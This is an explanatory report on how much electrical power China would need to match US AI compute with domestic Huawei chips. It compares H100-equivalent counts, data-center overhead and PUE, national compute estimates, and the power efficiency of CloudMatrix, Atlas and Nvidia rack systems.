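# How much power China would need to match US AI compute with its own chips

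## How is a compute target turned into gigawatts?

Companies train and run AI models in data centers that hold tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips, and a data center's electricity supply limits how many it can run. US export controls restrict China's access both to the best of these chips and to the machines that make them, so Chinese firms have moved more of their work onto chips designed at home, above all Huawei's. Those chips do less computing per watt than the American ones, so matching a given amount of American computing power ("compute") with them takes more electricity. Analysts estimate how much more by multiplying a few quantities together, but their published answers differ a good deal because they use different inputs and mean different things by "matching".

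### Measuring compute

An AI chip, or AI accelerator, is a processor that does many simple calculations at once, which suits the arithmetic in AI models. The main examples here are Nvidia's GPUs and Huawei's Ascend chips. Engineers rate these chips in FLOP/s, the number of arithmetic operations a chip can do per second. The rating depends on how many bits each number takes up. A chip can usually do about twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers (the FP8 format) as with more precise 16-bit numbers (FP16). To add up chips of different makes, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e), named after the Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. *AI Chip Sales*, a database from the research organization Epoch AI, divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's rate of 1.979 petaFLOP/s (about two million billion operations per second), then multiplies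 the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 does about 2.3 times as many operations per second as the H100, so a million TPUv7s count as 2.3 million H100e.

The H100e measures only peak arithmetic, but a chip also needs memory fast enough to keep it supplied with data. The H20, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market under the export rules, counts for only about 0.15 H100e. Yet ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an article in a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, judges it arguably better than the H100 at answering users' requests because its memory is so fast. A smaller problem is that Huawei's Ascend 910C does not natively support FP8, so Epoch AI compares its FP16 rate with the H100's.

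Chinese chips use more energy per operation partly because Chinese factories can't print transistors, the switches that do the computing, as finely. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023) attributes most of a processor's energy use to switching its transistors and charging the wires between them. Switching a transistor takes energy proportional to CV², where C is its capacitance (roughly, how much charge it holds per volt) and V is the voltage. Voltages have more or less stopped falling, but each new manufacturing process still reduces the capacitance, and so the energy per switch, as *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems* (2026) explains. A chip made on an older process has larger transistors and longer wires, so it uses more energy for the same multiplication. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer,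 fits 113 million transistors into a square millimeter on its best process in mass production, according to Epoch AI, against roughly 224 million on the TSMC process in Taiwan that makes Nvidia's Rubin chips. Density doesn't measure energy use directly, and chip design and memory matter too, but the older process puts Huawei's engineers at a disadvantage that they have to make up elsewhere.

### Power, energy and the whole building

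Power is the rate at which energy is used, measured in watts. A site that draws one gigawatt (GW) through all 8,760 hours of a year uses 8,760 gigawatt-hours, or 8.76 terawatt-hours (TWh), of energy. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* puts Seattle's electricity consumption at about 9 TWh a year, an average of about 1 GW.

Data centers use 60–80% of their power capacity on average because of idle time and maintenance, according to Epoch AI, so a 1 GW site would use roughly 5.3 to 7.0 TWh a year (own arithmetic). The grid has to be able to deliver the full gigawatt at peak demand, while the terawatt-hours show how much electricity a country's power plants must generate for the site over the year. Estimates of what China needs are usually given in gigawatts of capacity, so they need to be converted to terawatt-hours before they can be compared with a year's electricity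 output.

The power figure also depends on where on the site it is measured. The chips' rated power is less than half of what an AI data center draws. For a site with Nvidia's GB200 servers, Epoch AI estimates that the other components inside the servers bring the total to 1.53 times the power of the chips alone. Switches and management computers outside the servers multiply that by 1.14, and cooling, lighting and electrical losses multiply it again by 1.4, so the whole site draws about 2.44 times the power of the chips. If 100,000 chips were each rated at a hypothetical 1,000 watts, the chips alone would draw 100 MW, all the computing equipment together about 174 MW, and the whole site about 244 MW.

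The middle number is IT power, which covers servers, storage and networking but not cooling. The last is facility power. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is facility power divided by IT power. *PUE*, a glossary entry from the Green Grid, the industry consortium that promoted the metric, defines the ratio using energy. In its example, a site whose overhead equals its IT energy has a PUE of 2.0. A PUE of 1.0 would mean that every watt reached the IT equipment.

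Operators usually report PUE as an annual average, but estimating how many gigawatts a site needs requires the peak value. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, peak PUE is total facility capacity divided by IT capacity and should be slightly higher than the average, because cooling uses the most power on hot summer days.

### The formula

Analysts can build a Chinese figure from the bottom up, by counting chips and multiplying by 2.44 or whatever overhead fits the equipment. It is often simpler to start from a US site and scale its power:

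**Chinese facility power = US facility power × power ratio × (US realized performance ÷ Chinese realized performance) × (Chinese PUE ÷ US PUE)**

Dividing the US site's facility power by its PUE gives its IT power. Multiplying that by the power ratio gives the IT power that Chinese equipment would need for the same peak compute. The performance term then accounts for the extra equipment needed to do the same useful work, and the Chinese PUE adds cooling and losses back.

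The answer scales with the US figure, so any error in that figure carries through in proportion. The most common mistake is to confuse IT power with facility power. Across the 99 AI data centers that Epoch AI covered in late 2026, IT power totaled 15.7 GW and facility power 20.4 GW, which is 30% higher. Where operators disclose neither, Epoch AI estimates IT power from satellite images by counting and measuring the cooling units on roofs and beside buildings. In its methodology, Epoch AI estimates that these figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time.

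The power ratio is the IT power that a Chinese system needs per unit of peak compute, divided by the same quantity for a US system. Both sides must use the same number format and cover whole systems. A comparison of bare chips leaves out networking, and Huawei makes up for weaker chips by linking many more of them, which takes more switches and optical modules and therefore more power. The ratio must also exclude cooling, because the PUE term already accounts for it and a ratio based on facility power would count it twice. Epoch AI's estimates of IT power and compute for Huawei's Horinger site in Inner Mongolia and for Colossus 2 in Memphis give a ratio of roughly 2.5 (own arithmetic), though the Horinger figure rests partly on assumptions about chip efficiency.

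Realized performance is the share of a chip's peak rate that it achieves on real work. Peak FLOP/s is the rate when the arithmetic units never wait, but in practice they sit idle while data arrives from memory or other chips, and communication takes up more of the time in a large cluster. Realized performance also depends heavily on software, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to realize less than Nvidia because its software is far less mature. If Chinese systems achieve 80% of the US level, matching the work takes 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25 times the peak compute, or 25% more equipment. Idle chips draw less than their rated power, so the extra energy used over a year may well be less than 25%, but an operator who might run all the chips hard at once still needs the full 25% of extra power capacity.

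The PUE term matters least, simply because both numbers sit close to each other. Going from 1.2 to 1.3 adds about 8%.

This example uses round numbers invented for illustration. A US site draws 1 GW at a PUE of 1.2. The power ratio is 3, the share of peak performance that Chinese systems achieve is 80% of the US share, and the Chinese PUE is 1.3.

- US IT power: 1 ÷ 1.2 = 0.83 GW
- Chinese IT power for the same peak compute: 0.83 × 3 = 2.5 GW
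- Chinese IT power for the same useful work: 2.5 ÷ 0.8 = 3.125 GW
- Chinese facility power: 3.125 × 1.3 = 4.06 GW, or about 4.1 GW

Multiplying 1 GW by the power ratio alone would give only 3 GW. In this example, bringing the Chinese PUE down to the US level would save about 0.3 GW, closing the gap in realized performance would save about 0.8 GW, and lowering the power ratio from 3 to 2 would save nearly 1.4 GW. If the original 1 GW were IT power rather than facility power, the answer would rise to about 4.9 GW.

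The formula gives the electricity a Chinese site would need if it had enough chips to fill it. It does not account for whether China can make that many.

### What "matching" can mean

Even with every factor agreed, the answer depends on which US figure goes in at the start.

The compute target might be a single frontier data center. The largest that Epoch AI lists is Colossus 2, with 1,246 MW of IT power and compute of about 1.5 million H100e. Adding the 20–50% that Epoch AI allows for cooling and other overhead gives a facility power of roughly 1.5 to 1.9 GW (own arithmetic).

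*Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues for thinking at about this scale. It gives national totals of 14.3 million AI accelerators for the United States and 4.6 million for China, but considers them the wrong measure because what matters is whether China can concentrate enough compute for at least one of its labs to match American capabilities. That seems right if the worry is a particular training run, but it is less convincing as an account of what a leading lab needs. Ostrovsky's *What you need to know about AI energy use* points out that AI companies use many times as much compute on experiments, dead ends and unreleased models as on the final run. Serving customers takes still more compute.

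The target could also be one year's new chips. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will ship 23 million H100e in 2026, about fifteen times the compute of Colossus 2, and that Huawei will produce 880,000. The Nvidia figure differs from what the United States adds because Nvidia sells worldwide and the figure leaves out the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves.

The largest target is the whole installed stock. Epoch AI estimates that running every AI chip the major manufacturers had sold by the end of 2025 would take about 30 GW, including cooling and other overhead. This assumes that all the chips run at full power at once, and the US part is smaller because the total is worldwide. The 30 GW is sixteen to twenty times the facility power of Colossus 2, and the power China would need grows in the same proportion because the formula is a simple multiplication. If the US share were only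 two thirds, the US stock would still need more than ten times the power of Colossus 2. Data-center power has roughly doubled each year, so a year's additions are about half of the stock at the end of that year. The new chips' share of compute is even larger, because they do more work per watt.

Most estimates also specify that China matches US compute with domestic chips, which leaves out a large part of the compute China has. ChinaTalk estimates the total at about 2.8 million H100e (90% range 1.8 to 4.8 million), of which only about 904,000 comes from Chinese chip companies. Legal purchases of foreign chips, mostly Nvidia's, account for about 460,000 and smuggled chips for about 452,000. Chinese firms use the remaining million or so remotely, much of it in Southeast Asia, and it draws no power from China's grid. Domestic-chip estimates therefore assume that China relies only on its own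 designs, when it also uses Nvidia hardware at home and abroad, for which the power penalty is much smaller or absent.

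## How much US compute would China have to match?

At the end of 2025, running all AI chips in the United States at once would have taken roughly 22 GW, including cooling and the other equipment around them. This figure comes from two rough Epoch AI estimates, about 30 GW for all AI chips sold worldwide and a US share of about 72%. The total has grown a good deal since then.

### Power for the installed chips

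Epoch AI starts from the number of chips of each type that Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei have sold since the start of 2022, which it works out mostly from company accounts. It multiplies each number by the chip's thermal design power, the most the chip is rated to draw. It then multiplies the total by 2.5 to account for the power used by everything besides the chips. About 12 of the 30 GW therefore goes to the chips themselves (own arithmetic). The full 30 GW is close to New York State's peak electricity demand of around 31 GW.

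The multiplier of 2.5 is a weak point because Epoch AI applies it to every chip in the database, although it comes from a site with GB200 servers, as does the factor of 2.44. With a multiplier of 2.2, the total would be about 26 GW. Epoch AI also had to extrapolate some sales for the last quarter of 2025.

Some published power figures are far lower, apparently because they include only the chips. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) gives over 10 GW for more than 15 million H100e. That is about what 15 million H100s would draw at their rated 700 watts, excluding servers and cooling.

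According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. The US share comes from customs records and data on Chinese chip production. Applying the US share to power probably overstates the US figure slightly, since Chinese chips use more power for the same compute.

US AI data-center power for late 2026 has to be estimated from partial data. In September, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* database covered an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute at 86 sites. The 99 sites it covered later in the year had 20.4 GW of facility power. If they still held 44% of the compute and used a typical amount of power per unit of compute, the world total would be about 46 GW. If data-center power instead kept doubling each year, the total would reach 60 GW by the end of 2026. The US part would then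 be between 33 and 43 GW (own arithmetic).

### Why the national counts disagree

Published counts of each country's compute use different units and cover different chips. The brokerage Bernstein gives its figures in zettaFLOP/s, as Investing.com reported in March 2026 in *Can China achieve AI supremacy?* CSIS counts chips. ChinaTalk has two estimates for China in H100e, one based on chip supply and the other on the work Chinese companies need chips for.

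| Source | United States | China | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bernstein, in *Can China achieve AI supremacy?* | about 35 zettaFLOP/s | about 5 zettaFLOP/s | Total compute, number format not stated |
| CSIS | 14.3 million chips | 4.6 million chips | Chips expected by the end of 2025, without smuggled chips or foreign clouds |
| ChinaTalk, supply side | none given | 2.8 million H100e | Chips in China, smuggled ones included, plus chips rented abroad |
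| ChinaTalk, demand side | none given | 2.8 million H100e | Chips needed for China's estimated AI use |
| Epoch AI | 72% of world compute | about 10% | Where chips sold since 2022 ended up |

ChinaTalk's demand-side article quotes the supply-side result as 2.7 million, but the parts add up to 2.8 million.

Bernstein's 35 zettaFLOP/s for the US is about 18 million H100e if the number format is FP8 and about 35 million if it is FP16. FP8 fits the other evidence better. Epoch AI put the world's stock at about 20 million H100e, according to ChinaTalk, and 72% of that is about 14 million. In FP8, Bernstein's figure for China is 2.5 million H100e, close to ChinaTalk's estimate. If Bernstein used the same format for both countries, the ratio between them is seven to one in either format.

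Mixing number formats can distort the ratio too. CSIS credits the leading US labs with 2.21 million H100s at 4 petaFLOP/s each and compares the total with a Chinese government target of 300 exaFLOP/s for a national computing network, a ratio of about thirty. But 4 petaFLOP/s is twice the H100's ordinary FP8 rate, and appears to be the rate Nvidia quotes for calculations in which the chip can skip zeros. At the ordinary rate the ratio is about fifteen, and if the Chinese target is in FP16, the ratio falls to about seven (own arithmetic).

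An official Chinese figure has the same problem. A reader's comment under ChinaTalk's article cites a government speech that put China's AI compute at 1.59 zettaFLOP/s at the end of 2025, less than a third of Bernstein's number. If the speech used FP16, this would be about 1.6 million H100e, close to the 1.8 million that ChinaTalk counts inside China.

The three-to-one US lead in chips understates the lead in compute. The CSIS total of 4.6 million Chinese chips consists of 1.9 million H20s and similar chips, 1.9 million Huawei Ascends, and 790,000 A800s and H800s, the versions of the A100 and H100 that Nvidia made for China before the rules tightened in 2023. The H20s add so little computing power that the total comes to about 1.9 million H100e at ChinaTalk's conversion rates (own calculation).

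The two organizations also disagree about how many chips China bought. CSIS's H20 figure was partly a projection, and the sales ended in April 2025. ChinaTalk estimates that China bought about 1.5 million H20s. The gap is wider for the A800 and H800, where ChinaTalk counts about 237,000 and CSIS 790,000. Those sales ended in 2023, so later events can't explain the difference. It probably comes from their data sources, since CSIS relies on the research firm SemiAnalysis and ChinaTalk on Epoch AI.

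A country's share of compute depends on how chips are counted. If a Chinese company rents Nvidia chips from the US company Oracle in a Malaysian data center, the chips count toward Malaysia by location, the United States by ownership and China by use. ChinaTalk estimates that such rented chips total about a million H100e, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. China has about 14% of the world's compute if they are included and about 9% if they are not. The 9% figure is close to Epoch AI's 10%.

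US companies also use chips abroad. Five of them (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. That share is close to the 72% located in the United States only by coincidence, because the five have data centers in other countries and other companies own chips in the US. Ownership also doesn't show who uses the chips, since most leading AI developers don't own the ones they run on, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* database.

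A power estimate should count Chinese compute by location, because only chips in China draw on its grid. For the US, it makes more sense to count the compute American companies can use, wherever it is. ChinaTalk presumes that these companies have some access to nearly all the compute China doesn't, which would be about 17 million H100e instead of the 14 million located in the US.

Smuggled chips matter much more to the Chinese total than to the US one. ChinaTalk's estimate of 452,000 H100e is a quarter of the compute it finds inside China, but only about 3% of the US stock. The estimate is very uncertain. Its 2024 figure of 140,000 chips comes from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, which gives a range of 17,500 to 780,000. ChinaTalk raised its 2025 estimate from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e after news of a single case, an alleged plot by executives of the server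 maker Supermicro to sell $2.6 billion of Nvidia chips to China. Epoch AI estimates smuggling in two ways, from reports of chips leaving legitimate supply chains and from reports of their resale in China, and the results overlap substantially.

The close agreement between ChinaTalk's two estimates is weaker confirmation than it seems, because the demand-side estimate depends heavily on an assumption about how many chips are operating. Nick Corvino calculates that answering users' requests keeps the equivalent of 237,000 H100s busy around the clock. He assumes that deployed chips are busy 55% of the time, so the work takes about 431,000. Training adds 128,000, for a total of about 558,000. He then assumes that only 20% of all the chips China has bought are operating at any given moment, because many are in transit, newly installed or in reserve, which raises the total to 2.8 million. Assuming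 10% would give 5.6 million, and assuming 30% would give 1.9 million.

Corvino also seems to count some idle time twice. His figure of 128,000 already allows for training clusters sitting idle eight months of the year, and the 20% allows for them again. The supply-side count deserves more weight, at least for chips inside China.

Matching even a single US company would be a large task. Epoch AI estimates from OpenAI's disclosed power capacity that the company had about 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2025. That is almost as much compute as ChinaTalk estimates for all of China, and nearly twice its estimate for Chinese-designed chips.

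### One year's new chips

Nvidia will ship about 5.9 million AI chips in 2026, up from 4.5 million in 2025, according to Epoch AI. Most of the 2026 chips will be from its Blackwell Ultra and Rubin generations. On average, each can do as much arithmetic as almost four H100s, so together they equal 23 million H100e. That is more than the roughly 20 million H100e that all major chip designers combined had sold by around the end of 2025.

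Google's own chips add a good deal to this. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. That is 2 million H100e, double the previous quarter's figure. Nvidia has averaged a little under 6 million H100e a quarter this year, so TPU shipments were about a third as large. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* estimates that Google holds about 25% of all the compute sold since 2022, and that three quarters of its share is TPUs. Google's TPUs therefore make up nearly a fifth of the total (own arithmetic).

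Epoch AI has less confidence in its figures for Amazon's Trainium chips than in its figures for any other designer's chips, because the Trainium figures rest on indirect evidence and few analysts follow the chip. An earlier Epoch AI estimate put Nvidia's share at over 60% of all compute, with Google and Amazon making up much of the rest.

Nvidia's output for the year and Broadcom's for those two quarters total 26 million H100e. If 72% of that goes to the United States, the country gains at least 19 million H100e from 2026's chips, more than it had at the start of the year. This estimate leaves out Amazon and AMD chips and half a year of TPUs. It also counts chips as installed when they ship, though some will not be running until 2027.

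### Growth in compute and in gigawatts

The compute of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI, down from roughly 6 times in 2023. Growth may have slowed further, but the evidence is not statistically significant and may only reflect the gap between two generations of Nvidia chips. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's yearly output to reach nearly 100 million H100e by 2028, about four times this year's.

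Power grows more slowly than compute because each generation of chips does more work per watt. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a study of large AI computing clusters, found that the performance of the leading systems grew 2.5-fold a year while their power needs doubled. The gap is wider at individual data centers. According to Epoch AI, the record for compute at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, while the record for power has doubled every ten months. That is yearly growth of about 3.3-fold for compute and 2.3-fold for power. Compute per gigawatt has therefore risen by roughly 25% to 45% a year (own arithmetic).

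Colossus 2, a new site, also has more compute per gigawatt than the installed stock. The 20 million H100e sold by around the end of 2025 needed about 30 GW, or roughly 0.7 million H100e per gigawatt, while Colossus 2 has 0.8 to 1 million per gigawatt of facility power. So what China needs to match one gigawatt of US compute depends on when US buyers bought their chips.

Rubin could raise the figure much faster. Epoch AI reports Nvidia's claim that Rubin delivers 5.4 times the performance per megawatt of Blackwell, the previous generation. If a Chinese system needs 2.5 GW to match 1 GW of Blackwell, and Nvidia's claim holds for the work in question, the same system would need 13.5 GW to match 1 GW of Rubin. The United States could then raise China's power requirement more than fivefold by replacing Blackwell chips with Rubin, without using more power itself.

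That is an upper limit, and the actual figure will probably be much lower. Chinese chips will improve too, and Rubin chips make up only a small part of the US stock so far. Claims about performance on real work also include gains from faster memory and networking, not just arithmetic, so the gain in H100e per megawatt is likely to be smaller.

For some work, though, H100e understates how fast the US target is growing. Epoch AI also tracks the capacity to run AI agents, which carry out long, multi-step tasks and depend heavily on memory and the links between chips. That capacity grew 4.6 times in a year, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6 times. If China wants to match the number of agents that US companies can run, an estimate based on last year's H100e will be too low, and the error will grow each year that agent capacity grows faster than 8-bit compute.

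## How much more power do Chinese chips need for the same computation?

Huawei's flagship AI machine of 2025 needed about 2.3 times as much power as Nvidia's for each 16-bit operation. This is the best-documented power ratio, but it covers only one pair of machines and one number format. For the machines the two companies are selling or preparing now, the ratio for arithmetic is about 3 to 10, depending on which US chip and which peak figure are used. The ratio for memory speed is only about 1.3 to 2.2.

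### The CloudMatrix 384 and the GB200

Huawei's 2025 machine, the CloudMatrix 384, joins 384 Ascend 910C chips in 16 racks so that they work as a single computer. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025), in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, compared it with Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a single rack of 72 Blackwell chips. A 910C has about a third of a Blackwell's performance, but the CloudMatrix has more than five times as many chips, so it reaches 300 petaFLOP/s in a 16-bit format, compared with 180 for the Nvidia rack.

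*Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* (Tom's Hardware) gives the power figures from that comparison, 559 kW for the CloudMatrix and 145 kW for the GB200. Both figures include networking and storage, so they are close to IT power and can be used in the formula.

- CloudMatrix 384: 559 kW ÷ 300 petaFLOP/s = 1.86 kW per petaFLOP/s
- GB200 NVL72: 145 kW ÷ 180 petaFLOP/s = 0.81 kW per petaFLOP/s
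- Power ratio: 1.86 ÷ 0.81 = 2.3

The article by Patel and colleagues now has slightly higher figures of 4.1 times the power in total and 2.5 times per operation (2.6 in its subtitle). The differences are too small to matter much for a national estimate.

### Where the extra power goes

The chips themselves account for less than half of the gap. *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) lists the 910C at 700 watts, so the 384 in a CloudMatrix draw about 269 kW at full load. *AI Data Center Infrastructure* (2026), a chart from the Japanese bank MUFG, lists the Blackwell chip at 1,200 watts, or 86 kW for the 72 in a GB200 rack. Subtracting these from the totals leaves 290 kW for everything else in the CloudMatrix and 59 kW in the GB200 rack (own arithmetic).

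| Power per petaFLOP/s of 16-bit compute | CloudMatrix 384 | GB200 NVL72 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 0.90 kW | 0.48 kW | 1.9 |
| Everything else | 0.97 kW | 0.33 kW | 3.0 |
| Whole system | 1.86 kW | 0.81 kW | 2.3 |

The ratio of 1.9 for the chips mostly reflects the 910C's older manufacturing process. According to Patel and colleagues, TSMC made most of the 910C's processor dies (the pieces of silicon that do the computing) on its 7-nanometer process, which is older than the one Nvidia uses for Blackwell.

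The rest of the system includes host processors, switches and optical links, and the power it draws depends more on the number of chips than on their speed. Huawei needs 3.2 Ascends to do the arithmetic of one Blackwell, so it also needs about three times the supporting equipment. Even if each Ascend were as energy-efficient as a Blackwell, a system with 3.2 times as many chips would use about 1.8 times as much power as a Blackwell system for the same computation.

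Optical links also increase Huawei's power use. Nvidia connects the 72 chips in its rack with copper cables, which need little power but only work over short distances. Huawei's system spans 16 racks, four of which hold only switches, so it uses 6,912 optical transceivers, or 18 per chip, to turn electrical signals into light and back.

For a later product, Huawei (2026) claims that replacing 48,000 conventional optical modules with 5,500 units of a new design saves over 550 kW, or at least 11 watts for each module replaced. At that rate, the CloudMatrix's optical transceivers would use about 80 kW, more than a quarter of the power that doesn't go to the chips (own arithmetic). The true figure may be lower, because the CloudMatrix uses a simplified type of transceiver.

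In 2022 Nvidia announced a similar system that would have joined 256 H100s over optical links, but dropped it because, according to Patel and colleagues, it was too expensive, power-hungry and unreliable. Huawei accepted those drawbacks because its chips are weaker and because, in their view, China is short of advanced chips rather than electricity.

### Newer machines on both sides

Huawei's successor to the CloudMatrix is the Atlas 950 SuperPoD. *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* (Xu, 2025), a keynote by one of Huawei's chairmen, described a machine with 8,192 Ascend 950DT chips in 128 compute cabinets and 32 communication cabinets. It reaches 8 exaFLOP/s in FP8 and 16 in FP4, a 4-bit format that companies use mainly for running trained models. It had entered large-scale commercial use by September 2026, according to *Huawei unveils Ascend 960 SuperPoD as AI computing demand grows*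 (Global Times, 2026).

Xu did not give its power. The closest figure is a "100 kW power supply" in Huawei's *Atlas 950 SuperPoD Product Specifications*, apparently for each compute cabinet of 64 chips. A cabinet normally draws less than its supply can deliver, so this figure overstates Huawei's power use. It also leaves out the communication cabinets, one for every four compute cabinets, which understates the total.

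The 100 kW figure looks about right when checked against a smaller Huawei product. Glenn Lockwood, a supercomputing engineer who keeps notes on AI chips, lists a plug-in card that uses a related chip, the Ascend 950PR. The card does 804 teraFLOP/s in FP8 on just under 600 watts, or about 1.3 petaFLOP/s per kilowatt. The CloudMatrix draws about 2.1 times the power of its chips. With the same overhead, a system built from these cards would deliver about 0.64 petaFLOP/s per kilowatt, the same as an Atlas 950 cabinet drawing its full 100 kW. The match is partly luck, since the 950PR has slower memory than the 950DT and the overhead could have changed.

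The current US machines are racks of 72 Blackwell Ultra chips, and the next ones are racks of 72 Rubin chips. MUFG lists 1,400 watts per chip for Blackwell Ultra (the B300) and 2,300 for Rubin. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance* put Rubin's earlier rating at 1,800 watts and attributed the increase to higher clock speeds and faster memory.

The power of each whole rack has to be estimated from the power of its chips. In the GB200 rack, everything besides the chips adds 68% to the chips' power. Adding the same share gives about 169 kW for a Blackwell Ultra rack and 278 kW for a Rubin rack. The Rubin figure is probably too high, because the other equipment's power is unlikely to grow in proportion to the chips' power. If the other equipment needed only as much power as in the GB200 rack, the Rubin rack would draw about 224 kW, and every ratio against Rubin below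 would be about a quarter higher.

The table compares the machines. The FP4 chip ratings are from Epoch AI, except the higher Rubin figure, which is derived from TechRadar's *The battle of the SuperPods*. The last column was calculated for this report.

| System | Chips | Peak compute (petaFLOP/s) | Power (kW) | petaFLOP/s per kW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CloudMatrix 384 | 384 | 300 (FP16) | 559 | 0.54 |
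| GB200 NVL72 | 72 | 180 (FP16) | 145 | 1.24 |
| Atlas 950, one compute cabinet | 64 | 128 (FP4) | 100, supply rating | 1.3 |
| Blackwell Ultra rack | 72 | 972 (FP4) | about 169, estimated | 5.7 |
| Vera Rubin rack | 72 | 2,520 to 3,600 (FP4) | about 278, estimated | 9.1 to 12.9 |

For the same peak FP4 compute, the Atlas 950 needs about 4.5 times as much power as Blackwell Ultra and 7 to 10 times as much as Rubin.

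Xu claimed that the Atlas 950 SuperPoD would have 6.7 times the compute of the Rubin rack. That is correct in FP8, where the Rubin rack reaches about 1.2 exaFLOP/s. The SuperPoD's compute cabinets can draw up to 12.8 MW, about 46 times the power of the Rubin rack. By these figures, the SuperPoD needs about 7 times as much power for the same FP8 computation (46 ÷ 6.7).

### The Atlas 960 and Huawei Connect 2026

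Huawei first planned the next machine, the Atlas 960 SuperPoD, for late 2027, with 15,488 Ascend 960 chips and 30 exaFLOP/s in FP8. At its Connect conference in September 2026, it launched a smaller version with 4,096 chips, the Atlas 960E, which matches the Atlas 950's 8 exaFLOP/s in FP8 and 16 in FP4 with half as many chips. Global Times reported that Huawei had brought the 960DT version of the chip forward by three quarters, to the first quarter of 2027.

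Huawei did not give the Atlas 960E's total power at the conference, only the 550 kW it saves with new optics that sit right next to the chips and replace pluggable modules. That saving is about 134 watts per chip, and would be only about 4% of the machine's power if it drew as much as the Atlas 950.

Epoch AI expects SMIC to make the 960 chip on the same process as the 950, so doubling the compute probably takes about twice the silicon and close to twice the chip power. The supporting equipment's power per chip might stay about the same. If the chips draw about half of the system's power, as they do in the CloudMatrix, total power per chip rises by about half while the compute doubles. After subtracting the savings from the optics, the Atlas 960E would need about 5 times the power of a Rubin rack for the same FP4 compute, using the lower Rubin rating (own arithmetic).

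To match Rubin's efficiency, the Atlas 960E would have to run on about 430 watts per chip, including switches and host processors. Huawei's card with the weaker 950PR already needs nearly 600 watts by itself.

### How the choice of figure changes the ratio

These ratios depend heavily on the number format, most clearly for the 910C. It lacks native FP8, so it runs FP8 work at its 16-bit speed, while a Blackwell runs FP8 at twice its 16-bit speed. The CloudMatrix therefore needs 4.6 times the power of the GB200 for the same computation in FP8, compared with 2.3 times in 16-bit.

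Epoch AI's H100e conversion uses the 910C's 16-bit rate, which makes sense for work that needs 16-bit precision but overstates the chip's FP8 rate by a factor of two. This is also why the 910C counts as about three quarters of an H100, while the newer 950 counts as only about half of one.

The 950 supports FP8 and FP4, and most of its improvement is in those formats. In FP16, its fastest version reaches 547 teraFLOP/s according to Lockwood, against roughly 750 to 780 for the 910C. It is slower partly because Huawei gave it less silicon. Epoch AI puts its two computing dies at about 400 square millimeters each, down from about 665 on the 910C, probably because smaller dies are easier to make without defects on SMIC's process.

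The table gives the power ratios for each pair of machines, calculated for this report. The Blackwell FP8 rates assume that the chips run twice as fast in FP8 as in FP16.

| Chinese system | US system | FP16 | FP8 | FP4 | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CloudMatrix 384 | GB200 | 2.3 | 4.6 | not supported | 1.8 |
| Atlas 950 | Blackwell Ultra | 3.0 | 3.3 | 4.5 | 1.3 |
| Atlas 950 | Vera Rubin | not estimated | about 7 | 7 to 10 | 2.2 |

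The ratio of roughly 2.5 between Huawei's Horinger site and Colossus 2 is close to the CloudMatrix's ratio in FP16, but it is not independent evidence because it partly depends on an assumed efficiency for the chips.

The range for Rubin in FP4 comes from two ratings of the same chip. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead per chip to reach about 17.5 times by 2027, which fits a Rubin with 35 petaFLOP/s against the Ascend 950's 2. (A Rubin Ultra with twice that against the Ascend 960's 4 would give the same ratio.) The TechRadar figure of 28.8 exaFLOP/s for 576 Rubin chips works out at 50 petaFLOP/s each. The higher rating appears to be for running models, where the chip can compress data that contains many zeros, and the lower one for ordinary arithmetic. Huawei's figures don't seem to include a gain from compression, so 35 is the fairer comparison and the power ratio is closer to 7 than to 10.

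A Rubin does 17.5 times as much FP4 arithmetic as an Ascend 950, but with its share of the rack it also uses about 2.5 times the power. The Ascend therefore needs about 7 times as much power (17.5 / 2.5) for the same arithmetic. Using 17.5 as the power ratio would overstate China's electricity needs by a factor of 2.5.

Huawei's own figures for the Ascend 950 also differ. Xu announced 1 petaFLOP/s in FP8 for each chip, but Huawei's *Atlas 650E Server Specifications* give 6.43 petaFLOP/s for eight 950DT chips, or 0.80 each. Lockwood lists versions of the 950DT with 28, 32 and 36 computing cores, and the server's figures fit the 28-core version. If Huawei uses that version in its SuperPoDs, they will have about a fifth less compute than the headline figure. Their power use would also fall, though probably by less.

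The power figure for Blackwell Ultra is similarly uncertain. Blablová and Rahman list the chip at 1,200 watts, 200 less than MUFG does, which would make the ratios against it about a sixth higher.

The gap is much smaller when measured by memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read its memory. The Ascend 950DT reads 4 terabytes per second, half as fast as Blackwell Ultra, but a cabinet of 64 uses less power than the Nvidia rack, so it needs only about 1.3 times as much power for the same bandwidth. Nvidia's Rubin chip reads 22 terabytes per second, which widens the ratio to about 2.2.

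Which of these ratios applies depends on the work. A model writing an answer rereads its stored parameters at every step, so memory often limits its speed. Training and reading the user's prompt depend more on arithmetic. If China wanted compute mainly for generating text, a ratio of about 2 would be reasonable. For training in FP8, it would be 3 to 7. Software and idle time also change the result, but they are part of realized performance.

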